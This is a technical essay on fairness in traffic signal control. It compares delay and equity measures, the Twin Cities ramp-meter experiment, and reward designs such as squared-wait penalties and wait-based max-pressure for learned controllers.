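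These thresholds do not apply to car drivers. *Analysis of Traffic Crashes Caused by Motorcyclists Running Red Lights* cites a study in Changsha, China, in which 0.14 percent of motorists ran red lights, compared with about 18.5 percent of pedestrians. That rate comes from ordinary reds, so it does not show what drivers do after waiting five or ten minutes. Some US states allow motorcyclists to go through a red if the sensor has failed to detect them. Illinois requires them to wait at least 120 seconds, and Virginia requires two minutes or two complete cycles, whichever is shorter, according to American Motorcyclist's *The ongoing struggle with non-motorcycle-friendly traffic signals continues…*.

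Total delay does not count crashes. If everyone in a simulator obeys the signal, the controller can hold a pedestrian or cyclist for three minutes without any risk that they will step into traffic. Someone who did cross on red would improve the score, because their delay would end sooner. A utilitarian who counted injuries as well as delay would therefore penalise long reds more than a total-delay reward does, especially at crossings with many pedestrians.

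### Measures that disagree

Other objections are to using a sum at all, even one that includes every harm. Siddique and colleagues note that a utilitarian objective may sacrifice some users to improve the total. They require a fair policy to satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle, by which an outcome improves when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Suppose one driver waits 10 seconds and another waits 300. Moving 60 seconds of waiting from the second driver to the first leaves total delay at 310 seconds, but is an improvement under the Pigou–Dalton principle.

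Riehl and colleagues match four ethical views to measures of delay. They use total travel time for utilitarianism and average delay for Harsanyi's view. For egalitarianism, which favours equal shares, they use the Gini coefficient. For the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off, they use the longest delay. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his principle to a queue of cars is a loose analogy.

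Raeis and Leon-Garcia measure fairness between individual vehicles with the 95th percentile of waits and with Jain's index, which comes from research on communication networks. For N vehicles with waits w, the index is

J = (Σw)² / (N · Σw²)

Jain's fairness index is 1 if all the waits are equal and 1/N if one of the N vehicles does all the waiting. The 95th percentile, which only the longest 5 percent of waits exceed, isn't tied to a particular ethical view, but it suits someone who wants very long waits to be rare and accepts that a few will occur.

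These measures can rank the same controllers in different orders. Suppose 100 drivers pass through an intersection under each of three controllers. Controller A makes 99 drivers wait 10 seconds and one wait 300. Controller B makes half wait 5 seconds and half wait 45. Controller C makes everyone wait 60.

| Measure | View | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total delay (s) | Utilitarian | 1,290 | 2,500 | 6,000 | A |
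| Average delay (s) | Harsanyi's | 12.9 | 25 | 60 | A |
| 95th percentile (s) | Few long waits | 10 | 45 | 60 | A |
| Longest delay (s) | Worst-off first | 300 | 45 | 60 | B |
| Gini coefficient | Egalitarian | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0 | C |
| Jain's index | Egalitarian | 0.17 | 0.61 | 1 | C |

Controller A does best on the 95th percentile because only one driver in 100 has a very long wait. Waits are also more equal under A by the Gini coefficient, because 99 drivers have identical waits, but they are more equal under B by Jain's index, which squares each wait, so that the 300-second wait dominates the result under A.

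Controller C is perfectly equal, but every driver waits longer under it than under B. For this reason, Raeis and Leon-Garcia warn that a high Jain's index is not always desirable. Equality can be one consideration among several, but pursuing it alone could make everyone worse off. Siddique and colleagues point out that focusing on the longest wait has a milder version of the same problem, because it gives no reason to help anyone except the worst-off person. A stricter rule, leximin, compares the worst-off first and, if they are equally badly off, moves on to the next worst-off.

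Total and average delay rank the controllers the same way in this example because each controller serves 100 drivers. The rankings can differ when controllers serve different numbers of drivers. In the Esslingen simulation by Riehl and colleagues, total travel time was almost the same under max-pressure (329 hours) as under SCOSCA (326 hours), but average delay was 14 percent higher under max-pressure. This is probably because max-pressure got 14 percent fewer vehicles through.

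All six measures also treat each trip as if a different person made it. A resident who loses two and a half minutes every morning is counted as 250 separate drivers a year, each with a tolerable delay. Measuring fairness between people would require tracking them from day to day, which raises privacy problems. Reporting waits by movement is a workable substitute, since most residents of a side street make the same movement when they leave.

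### The ramp meters of Minneapolis–St Paul

Minneapolis–St Paul tested the case for minimising total delay on real roads in 2000. A ramp meter is a traffic signal on a freeway entrance ramp that limits how fast cars join, making drivers wait on the ramp so that freeway traffic keeps moving. The region had about 430 meters, and by the late 1990s some drivers were waiting more than 20 minutes, according to *Metering Motoring* (2014), an account by the transport researcher David Levinson on streets.mn.

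Levinson writes that the engineers judged the meters by the flow and speed of freeway traffic, which they took as proof that total delay was falling. They did not consider ramp delay an important measure. The chief engineer told a newspaper that drivers without a faster route were people to "encourage to change jobs or change houses". A state senator campaigned against the meters, and in May 2000 the legislature insisted on an experiment in which they would be shut off.

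The meters were off from 16 October to 8 December. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), the official study, compared traffic in four freeway corridors before and during the shutdown.

| Measure, peak period | Result of turning the meters off |
|---|---|
| Average wait at metered ramps | Fell from 2.3 minutes to almost none |
| Travel time over about nine miles of freeway | Rose by 2.5 minutes (22 percent) |
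| Freeway throughput | Fell by 14 percent |
| Unpredictability of freeway travel time | Rose by 91 percent |
| Crashes, adjusted for the season | Rose by 26 percent |

Ramp metering saved drivers only slightly more time on the freeway than it added on the ramps. Cambridge Systematics estimated that metering saved the region 25,121 hours of ordinary travel time a year, worth $247,000, or less than 1 percent of its estimated annual benefit of $40 million. The largest benefits were 2.6 million fewer hours of unexpected delay, worth $25 million, and 1,041 fewer crashes, worth $18 million. The meters were worthwhile, but a comparison of normal travel times would miss most of their benefit.

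The team may have underestimated the travel-time saving, because many trips continued beyond the stretches where it measured speeds. *Ramp Meters on Trial* (Levinson and Zhang, 2006) was less favourable, concluding from several freeways in the afternoon peak that metering may not shorten trips at all once ramp delay is included.

The gains and losses also fell on different people. Only 54 percent of peak travellers in the test corridors routinely met a working meter. Most of the others used the faster freeway without waiting, often because they joined it outside the metered area. Levinson and Zhang found that meters helped long trips more than short ones. An earlier version of *Ramp Meters on Trial* reports that on US Route 169, trips of more than three exits became faster with metering and shorter ones became slower. A commuter who drove two exits every day lost time every day, and these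 losses added up instead of evening out.

Most corridor users wanted the meters modified, and their share rose from 60 percent to 70 during the shutdown. Shorter waits were among the most popular changes. Support for going back to the old system fell from about 20 percent to 10, while support for a permanent shutdown stayed at about 20. Most drivers had reported waits of five to six minutes, about twice the measured average for the whole peak period. Cambridge Systematics attributes this to drivers' usual tendency to overestimate waits, but notes that the reports match the measured waits in the busiest hour. Drivers may instead have remembered their worst trips accurately.

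The state turned the meters back on with faster release rates and then changed its goal. In 2002, it launched a system that limits waits to four minutes on local ramps and two minutes on ramps between freeways, according to the *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*, a summary by Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT). MnDOT's *Ramp meters* still lists both limits among the department's goals.

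Shorter waits on the ramps meant slower traffic on the freeway. Freeway speeds fell by 5 to 10 percent between 2000 and 2001, when the meters ran for fewer hours and released cars faster, according to US DOT, the federal transport department. *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation* (Michalopoulos, Xin and Hourdos, 2005) found that the 2002 system greatly reduced delays and queues on ramps. But *Improving Minnesota's Stratified Ramp Control Strategy* reports that the limit on waits also made the freeway perform worse. Drivers seem to have accepted the compromise. Support for a complete shutdown of the meters fell from 21 percent in 2000 to about 14 percent in 2001, which US DOT attributes to control strategies that limited waits.

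### Wrong goal, poor proxy or poor learning

The ramp meters had three separate faults, and a learned signal that neglects a side street can have any of them.

A reward is a poor proxy if it doesn't measure its designers' goal. The engineers wanted less total delay but monitored freeway speed and flow, which left out the queues on the ramps. For a learned signal, the misweighted, wrongly chosen or too narrow rewards that Pan and colleagues describe are all poor proxies. A count of vehicles is also a poor proxy if the goal is to save people's time, as is a count of minutes if the goal is to minimise how much people mind waiting. The remedy is to measure the right thing, which a committed utilitarian would want as much as anyone.

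Poor learning means the controller misses a policy that would score better on its own reward. Conventional control can fail in the same way. US DOT reports that a later metering algorithm substantially improved conditions on both the freeway and the ramps in a field test. Some of the earlier conflict between the two therefore came from poor control. For a learned signal, the designer can use the forced-green comparison to tell poor learning from heavy discounting.

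If the reward measures what it should and the controller has learned well, but people still reject the outcome, then the objective is wrong. Minnesota kept its four-minute limit even though the limit slowed the freeway, which suggests that the state was no longer trying to minimise total delay alone. The two-car rule at the invented intersection presents the same choice. A city that finds its five-minute waits unacceptable has to change the controller's objective.

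## Charging more for long waits

A designer can change the objective so that each second of waiting adds a larger penalty the longer a vehicle has already waited. A lone car then adds little to the total penalty at first, but its share keeps growing until holding the car adds more to the total than letting it through.

### A penalty that grows with the wait

The reward that Raeis and Leon-Garcia propose does this with one extra number, α. In each second, a vehicle that has waited d seconds so far costs the controller

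1 + α(2d − 1)

With α = 0, this is a queue-length reward. With α = 0.01, a vehicle's first second of waiting adds 1.01 to the penalty, its 60th adds 2.19 and its 300th adds 6.99.

Adding up the charges gives the cost of a whole wait of w seconds. The ones add up to w. The terms 2d − 1 are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first w odd numbers always add up to w² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9, for example). Without discounting, the vehicle therefore costs

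w + αw²

If each car's penalty is its wait in seconds plus α times the square of that wait, with α = 0.01, one car that waits three minutes has a penalty of 180 + 324 = 504. Eighteen cars that wait ten seconds each have the same total delay but a combined penalty of 180 + 18 = 198. For a given total delay and number of cars, a smaller sum of squared waits also means a higher Jain's index.

Evidence on how people experience waiting can help in choosing α. With α = 0.01, a second of waiting counts about seven times as much after five minutes as at the start, which is within the factor of 12 from the Minneapolis–St Paul survey of ramp waits. Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested α = 2. If waits are measured in seconds, the 60th second then counts 80 times as much as the first. Perceived time can't justify so steep an increase, which works more like a penalty for breaking a limit.

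### The lone car at the invented intersection

At the invented intersection, one interruption delays 60 main-road cars by 450 seconds in total. Their waits are spread evenly between 0 and 15 seconds, so the squared waits average 15²/3 = 75 and add up to 4,500. With α = 0.01, the interruption cost becomes

K = 450 + 0.01 × 4,500 = 495

K rises by only 10 percent because no main-road driver waits long.

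Now suppose one side-street car has waited d seconds, and the controller compares serving it now with serving it one second later. The extra second costs 1 + 0.01(2d − 1). It also brings a 1-in-300 chance that a second car arrives and shares the green, which would save an interruption costing 495. The expected saving is 495/300 = 1.65. The car should get its green once the extra second costs at least that much:

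1 + 0.01(2d − 1) ≥ 1.65, so d ≥ 33

The driver waits at most about 33 seconds, compared with an average of five minutes under the two-car rule. The 33-second figure comes from an approximation that looks only one second ahead and assumes that the next car would otherwise need its own interruption. A calculation over many services gives about 31 seconds.

The table repeats the one-step comparison for other values of α. Its last column gives ordinary delay, in vehicle-seconds per second, without the squared term.

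| α | Cost of a car's 60th second | K | Lone car served after | Total delay added per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 450 | a second car arrives (5 minutes on average) | 1.25 |
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 454.5 | 258 s | 1.32 |
| 0.01 | 2.19 | 495 | 33 s | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 12.9 | 900 | 11 s | 1.48 |
| 2 | 239 | 9,450 | 8 s | 1.49 |

With α = 0.01, total delay is 16 percent higher than under the two-car rule but still slightly lower than if the controller served every car immediately. In nine cases out of ten, no second car arrives within the 33 seconds. Raising α above 0.1 brings the side street little further benefit, because it also increases the penalty for main-road drivers' waits.

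Discounting weakens the effect of the squared term. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a decision every 5 seconds, a total-delay reward made the first driver wait 15 minutes on average. By the one-step comparison, adding the squared term with α = 0.01 cuts this to about three minutes rather than 33 seconds, because discounting still favours putting off the interruption. The wait is now bounded, though, because the future penalty grows with every second the car has waited and eventually exceeds K.

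### A comparison of two values of α

Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested their reward in SUMO at a four-way intersection. The major road has three lanes in each direction, and a car arrives from each side every 5 seconds. The minor road has two lanes in each direction, and its traffic comes in bursts. The signal has two phases, one per road, with a minimum green of 7 seconds and a yellow of 3 seconds. After the minimum green, the controller decides every 5 seconds whether to switch.

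They trained one controller with α = 0 and another with α = 2. During training, the 95th percentile wait and the longest wait were both much shorter with α = 2. They didn't report average waits for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much total delay increased as a result.

A separate test compared the controller with α = 2 against two hand-written rules, max-pressure and self-organising traffic lights. The self-organising rule switches the signal when enough vehicles are waiting at red and the number approaching the green is within a set range. On the major road, the longest wait was shorter under the learned controller than under either rule. On the minor road, the learned controller and max-pressure did about equally well, but far more drivers had extreme waits under the self-organising rule.

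Max-pressure ignores waiting time, so its good result on the minor road suggests that quiet traffic was easy to serve in this test. The minor road averages about one car every 15 seconds in each direction, compared with one every five minutes on the invented side street. The test also has no separate phase for left turns, which are often the quietest movements at an intersection.

### Rewards that look similar

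Ducrocq and Farhi's reward, which they call "total squared delay", squares each vehicle's speed rather than its waiting time. A car moving at half the speed limit adds a penalty of 0.75, compared with 0.5 under an unsquared formula. The reward therefore penalises slow traffic more heavily, but it adds no extra penalty when a driver has waited five minutes.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, increase the reward for releasing a vehicle instead of the charge for holding it. A vehicle that passes the light T seconds after coming within range earns the controller

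T^η

points, where η is called the equity factor. With η = 0, this is a plain throughput reward. With η = 0.25, the value they chose, a vehicle earns 2 points after 16 seconds and 4 points after 256, so the extra weight for a very late vehicle is modest.

A larger reward for releasing vehicles that have been in range longer gives the controller a reason to hold vehicles back. To prevent this, Yan and colleagues require the reward for releasing a lone vehicle now to exceed the discounted reward for releasing it a second later: T^η > γ(T + 1)^η, where T is the vehicle's time in range in seconds and γ is the discount factor per second. If γ is 0.99, any η up to about 0.6 meets the condition for a vehicle that has been in range for a minute. For one that arrived ten seconds ago, the limit is about 0.1, and with η = 0.25 the controller would get the most reward by waiting until the vehicle had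 been in range for about 25 seconds. Yan and colleagues describe their method as giving only a rough bound.

They also corrected a flaw in how controllers discount. Their controller decides every second, but a change of phase adds 5 seconds of yellow and red. If it discounts once per decision, those 5 seconds pass without discounting, so the controller overvalues switching. Yan and colleagues discount by elapsed seconds, which they call adaptive discounting. Without it, controllers struggled to learn a good policy in either light or heavy traffic.

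With adaptive discounting, η = 0 did better than η = 1 in light traffic and worse in heavy traffic, while η = 0.25 did best overall. In simulated hours with 3,500 to 4,500 vehicles, the final controller got 93 percent of them through, compared with 89 percent for max-pressure. With one day's traffic from an intersection in Freiburg, average travel time was nearly 30 percent lower than under the conventional controllers. The evidence for equity is a low standard deviation of travel times among vehicles that got through, which excludes vehicles still waiting at the end.

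Another option is to charge only for the longest current wait. At the invented intersection, the 60 delayed main-road drivers then count only as much as the one at the front of their queue. That driver's wait rises to 15 seconds and falls back to zero over 75 seconds, so the charge for the interruption is 15 × 75/2 = 562.5. By the one-step comparison, the lone car gets a green after about 2 seconds. This suits a designer who puts fairness first. Li and colleagues did so in 2020 with a learned controller that Riehl and colleagues describe as dedicated to fairness rather than efficiency.

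Limiting the longest waits adds more to average delay when traffic is heavy. *Fair, Real-Time Control of a Traffic Signal* compares several rules that respond to traffic as it arrives. They all performed about equally well at low and moderate loads. At higher loads, minimising total delay was extremely unfair to some vehicles, while minimising the longest delay was much fairer but could make average delay slightly worse than under a fixed plan. A compromise called proportional fairness came close to the best results for both fairness and average delay. In Ingolstadt, multiplying the longest wait by the queue length also gave shorter average waits than using the longest wait alone.

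According to *FitLight* (2025), another controller, *FairLight*, relates each vehicle's waiting time to its driving time, and *FELight* considers vehicles' extra waiting time. In *Fair and Efficient Traffic Light Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) minimise differences in waiting time between drivers while also pursuing high throughput.

### Max-pressure rules that count waiting time

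Hand-written rules can take long waits into account without any training. In *Delay-Based Traffic Signal Control for Throughput Optimality and Fairness*, Wu, Ghosal and colleagues (2018) replace the queue length in max-pressure with the head-of-line wait, which is the time since the first vehicle in the queue entered the network. They wanted to avoid neglecting short queues that no other vehicles join, which researchers in wireless networks call the "last packet problem".

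Suppose two main-road lanes and one side-street lane each release half a car per second, and a moving main-road car reaches the stop line 10 seconds after entering. The main road's pressure is 2 × 0.5 × 10 = 10. If one car is waiting on the side street, the pressure there is 0.5 times its wait in seconds, so it gets a green after 20 seconds, whether or not another car joins it.

Wu and colleagues prove that this rule, like ordinary max-pressure, keeps queues finite whenever any signal plan could. The proof relies on the fact that if cars arrive at a steady rate λ and the first in line has waited w seconds, the queue is λw, because every car that arrived since is still there. When queues are long, choosing by wait is therefore like choosing by queue length divided by arrival rate. A growing queue still gets served, but each car in a quiet lane counts for more than one in a busy lane.

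The simulation used an intersection with eight lanes, two of which carried a fifth as much traffic as the busiest. The head-of-line rule raised Jain's index by more than 0.3 at best and made very long waits on the quiet lanes much rarer, but the average queue grew slightly. Control based on a weighted mix of wait and queue length was still much fairer than queue-based control and kept the average queue almost as short. The simulated signal loses no time when it changes phase, so these results probably understate how much the head-of-line rule lengthens queues.

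The head-of-line rule counts only the first car's wait. *TD-MP* (Liu and Gayah, 2022) instead adds up the delay of all vehicles on an approach since they joined it. Liu and Gayah's earlier max-pressure rule counted only the delay in the latest time step, which they show is equivalent to counting stopped vehicles. In a small example of the difference, one car waits for phase 1 while one car per second arrives for each of phases 2 and 3. The signal updates every 4 seconds, and changing phase takes no time.

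In each step, the lone car adds 4 seconds of delay. The four cars that arrive at whichever busy phase is red add 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 seconds. Under the earlier rule, the signal alternates between the busy phases forever because 6 exceeds 4. Under the cumulative rule, the lone car gets a green after two steps because its total of 8 exceeds 6.

This rule is closely related to the squared penalty. While vehicles wait, the sum of their squared waits grows at a rate equal to twice the sum of their waits. The rule gives green to the largest cumulative delay, scaled by saturation flow, so it targets the part of the squared penalty that is growing fastest, but without looking ahead.

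Liu and Gayah compared the two rules in SUMO at a single intersection with 3 seconds of lost time per signal change. Under the earlier rule, in the most uneven traffic, drivers turning left from the quieter road were delayed on average 59 seconds longer than drivers going straight on the busier road, although the average delay for all drivers was only about 19 seconds. The cumulative rule reduced the standard deviation of delay by 13 percent in balanced traffic and by 35 percent in the most uneven traffic, while raising average delay by less than 2 seconds per vehicle. On a grid of 16 intersections, the cumulative rule made delays more equal than three other max-pressure rules did in most cases, and it sometimes had the lowest average delay.

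In return, Liu and Gayah gave up the guarantee that queues stay finite whenever possible, because their rule does not always serve the busiest phase. They argue that this matters little in practice, since the proof of that guarantee assumes unlimited room for queues.

### Measuring each driver's wait

Penalising waiting time requires measuring it, and the cumulative rule needs to know exactly when each vehicle arrives and leaves. Connected vehicles can supply this information, but a lone unconnected car has a weight of zero however long it waits. When only 20 percent of vehicles were connected, average delay under the rule rose to 186 seconds in balanced traffic.

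The reward of Raeis and Leon-Garcia needs less information. If N vehicles have waited a total of D seconds, the charge for one second is N + α(2D − N), so the only measurements needed are N and D. While the light is red, no vehicles leave, so D grows each second by the number of vehicles in the queue. If the queue is 1, 1 and then 2 over three seconds, D is 1, 2 and then 4. A detector that counts the queue can therefore supply both totals.

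Their procedure for estimating D sets it to zero for every approach at each change of phase. With two phases, this is harmless for drivers who get through on the next green, but the recorded wait of anyone left behind restarts from zero. At an intersection with four phases, the same procedure would also erase the waits on a side street that stays red while the signal switches between two main-road phases. To keep those waits, designers would have to reset D only for the movements that get a green and lengthen SUMO's default 100-second memory for accumulated waiting.

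### Large penalties and very old vehicles

Steep penalties can make training harder. With α = 2, the penalty is 39,900 per second when 100 cars in a jam have each waited 100 seconds. When five cars in normal traffic have each waited 5 seconds, it is 95, about 420 times smaller. Under a queue-length reward, the ratio is only 20. A 1 percent error in the controller's estimate for the jam is therefore larger than the whole penalty in normal traffic, so the network may learn little beyond how to avoid jams.

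Jams are common early in training, when the controller acts largely at random. Raeis and Leon-Garcia ended a run early if queues exceeded 100 vehicles, because the controller would otherwise spend a long time in jams it had not learned to clear. Scaling the reward helps only partly. Ducrocq and Farhi divide their penalty by the largest value so far in training. If the penalty rose steeply with waiting time, one bad jam would make that value so large that all ordinary traffic would look almost equally good.

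One vehicle can also dominate the decision. With α = 2, a car that has waited five minutes adds as much charge per second as 31 cars that have waited ten seconds each. This is the intended effect if the driver is waiting for a green. But if the car has broken down, or a sensor mistakes a parked van for a waiting one, the charge keeps rising even after the light turns green. The controller may then keep stopping the main road to give a green that nobody uses. Capping the charge prevents this, but it also weakens the protection for real drivers with very long waits.

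### More switching, and no firm limit

Serving cars sooner requires more phase changes, which matter most when the intersection is near capacity. Suppose main-road traffic at the invented intersection rises to 0.95 cars per second. Serving each side-street car separately stops the main road for 15 seconds in every 300, or 5 percent of the time, which is all the time it has to spare. With random arrivals, the main-road queue would then grow without limit. Serving two side-street cars at a time would leave 2.5 percent of the time spare.

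Al Asif and colleagues review several ways to limit switching in max-pressure control. One switches only when another phase's pressure exceeds the current phase's by a margin that grows with the lost time. Liu and Gayah reduce the saturation flow of every red phase by the share of the step lost in changing. If a step lasts 5 seconds and 3 are lost, a waiting movement's delay is weighted at 40 percent, so it needs 2.5 times as much delay to get the green. These corrections save capacity but lengthen the wait for a lone car.

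A rising charge also sets no fixed limit on anyone's wait, because how long a car can wait depends on the other traffic. At 0.95 main-road cars per second and α = 0.01, K is about 2,351. A lone car can then wait 342 seconds under the one-step comparison, or about 250 seconds under the calculation over many services. At 0.8 cars per second, the wait is about half a minute.

When traffic exceeds capacity, the side-street wait can be far longer. Suppose the main-road queue will last another half hour, one car leaves it per second, and each car already waits a minute. A 15-second interruption makes every later car wait 75 seconds instead of 60. With α = 0.01, this adds 15 + 0.01 × (75² − 60²) = 35.25 to the penalty for each of them. Holding the side-street car for one more second spares one main-road car that extra wait. The side-street car's own penalty grows by 35.25 per second only after it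 has waited 28 and a half minutes. Raising α shortens this wait, but never below about 17 minutes, because it also increases the penalty for the main-road drivers.

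## Weighting and comparing movements

A penalty that grows with waiting time applies to every vehicle in the same way. A designer who already knows which movement the controller neglects can instead give that movement more weight, or reward the controller for treating movements evenly.

### A fixed weight on the side street

The simplest change is to multiply all delay on the side street by a fixed number w. At the invented intersection, the controller should then serve the side street once n cars are waiting, where n is the smallest number for which

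w · n(n + 1)/2 ≥ μK

With 0.8 main-road cars per second, μK is 1.5, so a weight of 1.5 is enough to give a lone car an immediate green. The table shows how the required weight changes with main-road traffic and how long the first car waits if the weight stays at 1.5.

| Main-road arrivals per second | K (vehicle-seconds) | Weight needed to serve a lone car at once | First car's average wait, no weight | First car's average wait, weight of 1.5 |
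|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 112.5 | 0.4 | none | none |
| 0.80 | 450 | 1.5 | 5 minutes | none |
| 0.90 | 1,012.5 | 3.4 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 2,137.5 | 7.1 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

A weight chosen for ordinary traffic is therefore too low at rush hour. Discounting also raises the required weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a decision every 5 seconds, comparing a green now with a green one decision later gives a required weight of about 4.4 instead of 1.5.

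Setting the weight high enough for the busiest hour causes problems when traffic exceeds capacity. In the earlier rush-hour example, a second of green releases twice as many cars on the main road as on the side street. With any weight below 2, the main road gets all the green it can use, and the side-street queue grows by 6 cars a minute. Above 2, the side street gets all it can use, and the main-road queue grows by 12. A city might prefer a compromise in which the main-road queue grows by 6 cars a minute and the side-street queue by 3, but no weight makes that split score better than every other, since at exactly 2 all the splits tie.

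Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, objects that weighted sums in general give little control over the trade-off between objectives.

A fixed weight, like total delay itself, ignores how long a driver has already waited. It also doesn't shift to a left turn from the main road if that becomes the neglected movement. Some training methods use a Lagrange multiplier to adjust a weight automatically until waits meet a limit.

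### Weights that follow the worst-off movement

Another approach attaches the weights to ranks instead of roads. The generalised Gini function, which comes from the economics of inequality, sorts the movements by how badly off they are and gives the largest weight to the worst. For waits d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ d_D, the quantity to minimise is

G = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_D·d_D, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0

Siddique and colleagues halve the weight at each rank, giving 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The table applies those weights to average waits, in seconds, on three movements under three invented policies.

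| Policy | Main road, through | Main road, left turn | Side street | Plain sum | G | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 90 | 120 | 102.5 | 90 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 60 | 130 | 87.5 | 60 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 55 | 165 | 96.25 | 55 |

For policy A, G is 90 + 20/2 + 10/4 = 102.5. A has the lowest plain sum of waits, C has the lowest maximum wait, and B, the compromise, has the lowest G. If the left turn had the 90-second wait and the side street the 20-second one, A's G would be the same, because the largest weight would move to the left turn.

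The weights determine how much extra waiting the designer will accept on other movements to help the worst-off one. Here, taking one second off the longest wait is worth adding up to four seconds to the shortest. Minimising G is close to minimising the plain sum of the waits when the weights are nearly equal, and close to minimising the longest wait when almost all the weight is on the first rank.

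The result also depends on what the designer measures for each movement. At the invented intersection, the two-car rule gives side-street drivers an average wait of 150 seconds and main-road drivers about one second. If G is calculated from these average waits, it strongly favours serving each car at once, because the side street is far worse off. But the main road has 240 times as many drivers, so its total delay under the two-car rule is higher, at 0.75 vehicle-seconds per second compared with 0.5 for the side street. Calculated from total delays, G is 0.75 + 0.5/2 = 1 for the two-car rule and 1.5 for immediate service. A formula meant to protect the worst-off road would then favour the two-car rule even more strongly than the intersection's total delay does.

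In their traffic experiment, Siddique and colleagues measured the total waiting time of the cars on each approach at every step. If this total adds up each car's wait so far, it grows faster the longer a car stands still, so it protects a lone driver better than a count of waiting vehicles would. They used SUMO to simulate heavy traffic at one intersection with four two-lane approaches. Every 10 seconds, the controller chose one of four phases. They adapted three standard learning algorithms to maximise fairness and ran each version 50 times.

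All three Gini versions spread waiting more evenly between the approaches than the ordinary versions did, but had longer average waits. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm in Alsaqabi's Kuwait controller, gave the best Gini score. Raising its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 made little difference.

Siddique and colleagues describe the increase in average waiting as limited. In Weng's earlier test on an eight-lane intersection, the average wait rose from 421 simulator steps to 427, or 1.5 percent, and waits became much more even across lanes. Both experiments compare whole lanes or approaches, so neither shows how long the first driver in a quiet lane waited.

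A controller may also need to track past benefits to be fair over time. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to two roads. Suppose the first road has received 10 units of benefit so far and the second none. The controller can now give 10 units to the second road or 5 to each. With a weight of 0.8 on the worse-off road and 0.2 on the other, a controller that ignores past benefits scores these options 2 and 5, so it splits the units. A controller that includes them scores the options 10 and 7, so it gives all 10 units to the second road.

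They also prove that choosing at random between actions can be fairer than any fixed rule. Their methods scored highest on fairness in tests on species conservation, resource gathering and web advertising, but were not tested on traffic signals.

### Shares of throughput

Raeis and Leon-Garcia propose a second controller that compares how many vehicles each road gets through. The designer gives each road a share φ, and the controller keeps a running difference

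δ = N_side/φ_side − N_main/φ_main

where N counts the vehicles that have passed while both roads had traffic near the intersection. With Q as the total queue, the reward is

r = −Q − β·|δ|

They set the shares at 1.5 for the main road and 1 for the side road, roughly in proportion to average traffic. If 30 main-road cars and 20 side-road cars get through, δ is zero. If 45 main-road cars get through instead, δ is −10. With their β of 0.01, this lowers the controller's reward by an extra 0.1 per step, a tenth of the penalty for one waiting car.

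The test used this design to protect the main road, where traffic was steady at 0.2 cars per second in each direction. Side-road traffic rose from 0.1 to 0.25 cars per second for 500 seconds in every 2,000. These surges disturbed main-road flow under max-pressure and self-organising lights. The learned controller kept that flow steady and had shorter average waits on both roads.

The method protects a very quiet road only weakly. At the invented intersection, shares in proportion to traffic would be 240 to 1. The main road releases 0.8 cars per second while a lone car waits, so the side street takes 300 seconds to fall one car behind its share. Even then, the extra penalty is only 1 percent of the penalty already incurred for the waiting car. The shortfall keeps growing if the controller still doesn't give the side street a green, and it carries over from one car to the next, so a much larger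 β could make the controller respond within a reasonable time.

### Equal queues in Colorado Springs

Islam and Li's *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* compares queues instead. The reward includes a "queue parity" penalty equal to the variance of the queues on the eight incoming directions,

σ² = (1/8) · Σ(qᵢ − q̄)²

where each queue qᵢ is scaled to a common range and q̄ is their average. The reward subtracts 0.2 times this variance.

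The controller steers robot vehicles and uses no traffic signals. Within 30 metres of an intersection, each robot vehicle decides whether to stop or go, and the human drivers behind it have to follow. Islam and Li simulated 18 intersections in Colorado Springs, varied the share of robot vehicles from 40 to 90 percent, and ran each setting ten times. They compared their controller with ordinary signals and with an earlier learned controller by Wang and colleagues that has no fairness term. Another version of their controller also sent robot vehicles along routes that had too few of them.

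The table gives the study's two fairness measures, maximum starvation and the 99th percentile of waits, in seconds.

| Robot vehicles | Starvation, earlier controller | Starvation, new controller | Starvation, new controller with routing | 99th percentile, earlier controller | 99th percentile, new controller | 99th percentile, new controller with routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 437 | 243 | 281 | 151 | 107 | 126 |
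| 50% | 344 | 255 | 211 | 128 | 103 | 96 |
| 60% | 270 | 229 | 177 | 143 | 95 | 70 |
| 70% | 272 | 196 | 109 | 88 | 71 | 55 |
| 80% | 330 | 192 | 152 | 102 | 84 | 64 |
| 90% | 375 | 140 | 70 | 128 | 61 | 48 |

With ordinary signals and no robot vehicles, maximum starvation was 500 seconds and the 99th percentile was 135 seconds. The measurement period lasted only 500 seconds, so the true maximum may have been longer. Yet the average wait over all vehicles was 7.1 seconds.

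Greater fairness did not reduce efficiency here. The new controller's average wait was 5.7 seconds with 40 percent robot vehicles and 3.7 seconds with 90 percent. With routing, the waits were 5.9 and 3.3 seconds. Average delay over the network fell from 47 seconds under signals to between 16 and 26 seconds under the learned controllers. The number of completed trips rose by 11 to 20 percent, and fuel use fell by about 6 percent.

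A built-in safety rule overrides a robot vehicle that tries to enter at a dangerous moment. When robot vehicles made up 60 percent or more of traffic, the rule blocked 15 to 22 percent of "go" decisions under the earlier controller and 3 to 8 percent under the new one. At 40 and 50 percent, the difference between the controllers was small.

Islam and Li credit the parity penalty for the fall in starvation, but their controller also receives warnings of likely conflicts and loses reward for entering when the risk is high. They did not run the controller with only the parity penalty removed, so the results do not show how much of the improvement the penalty caused.

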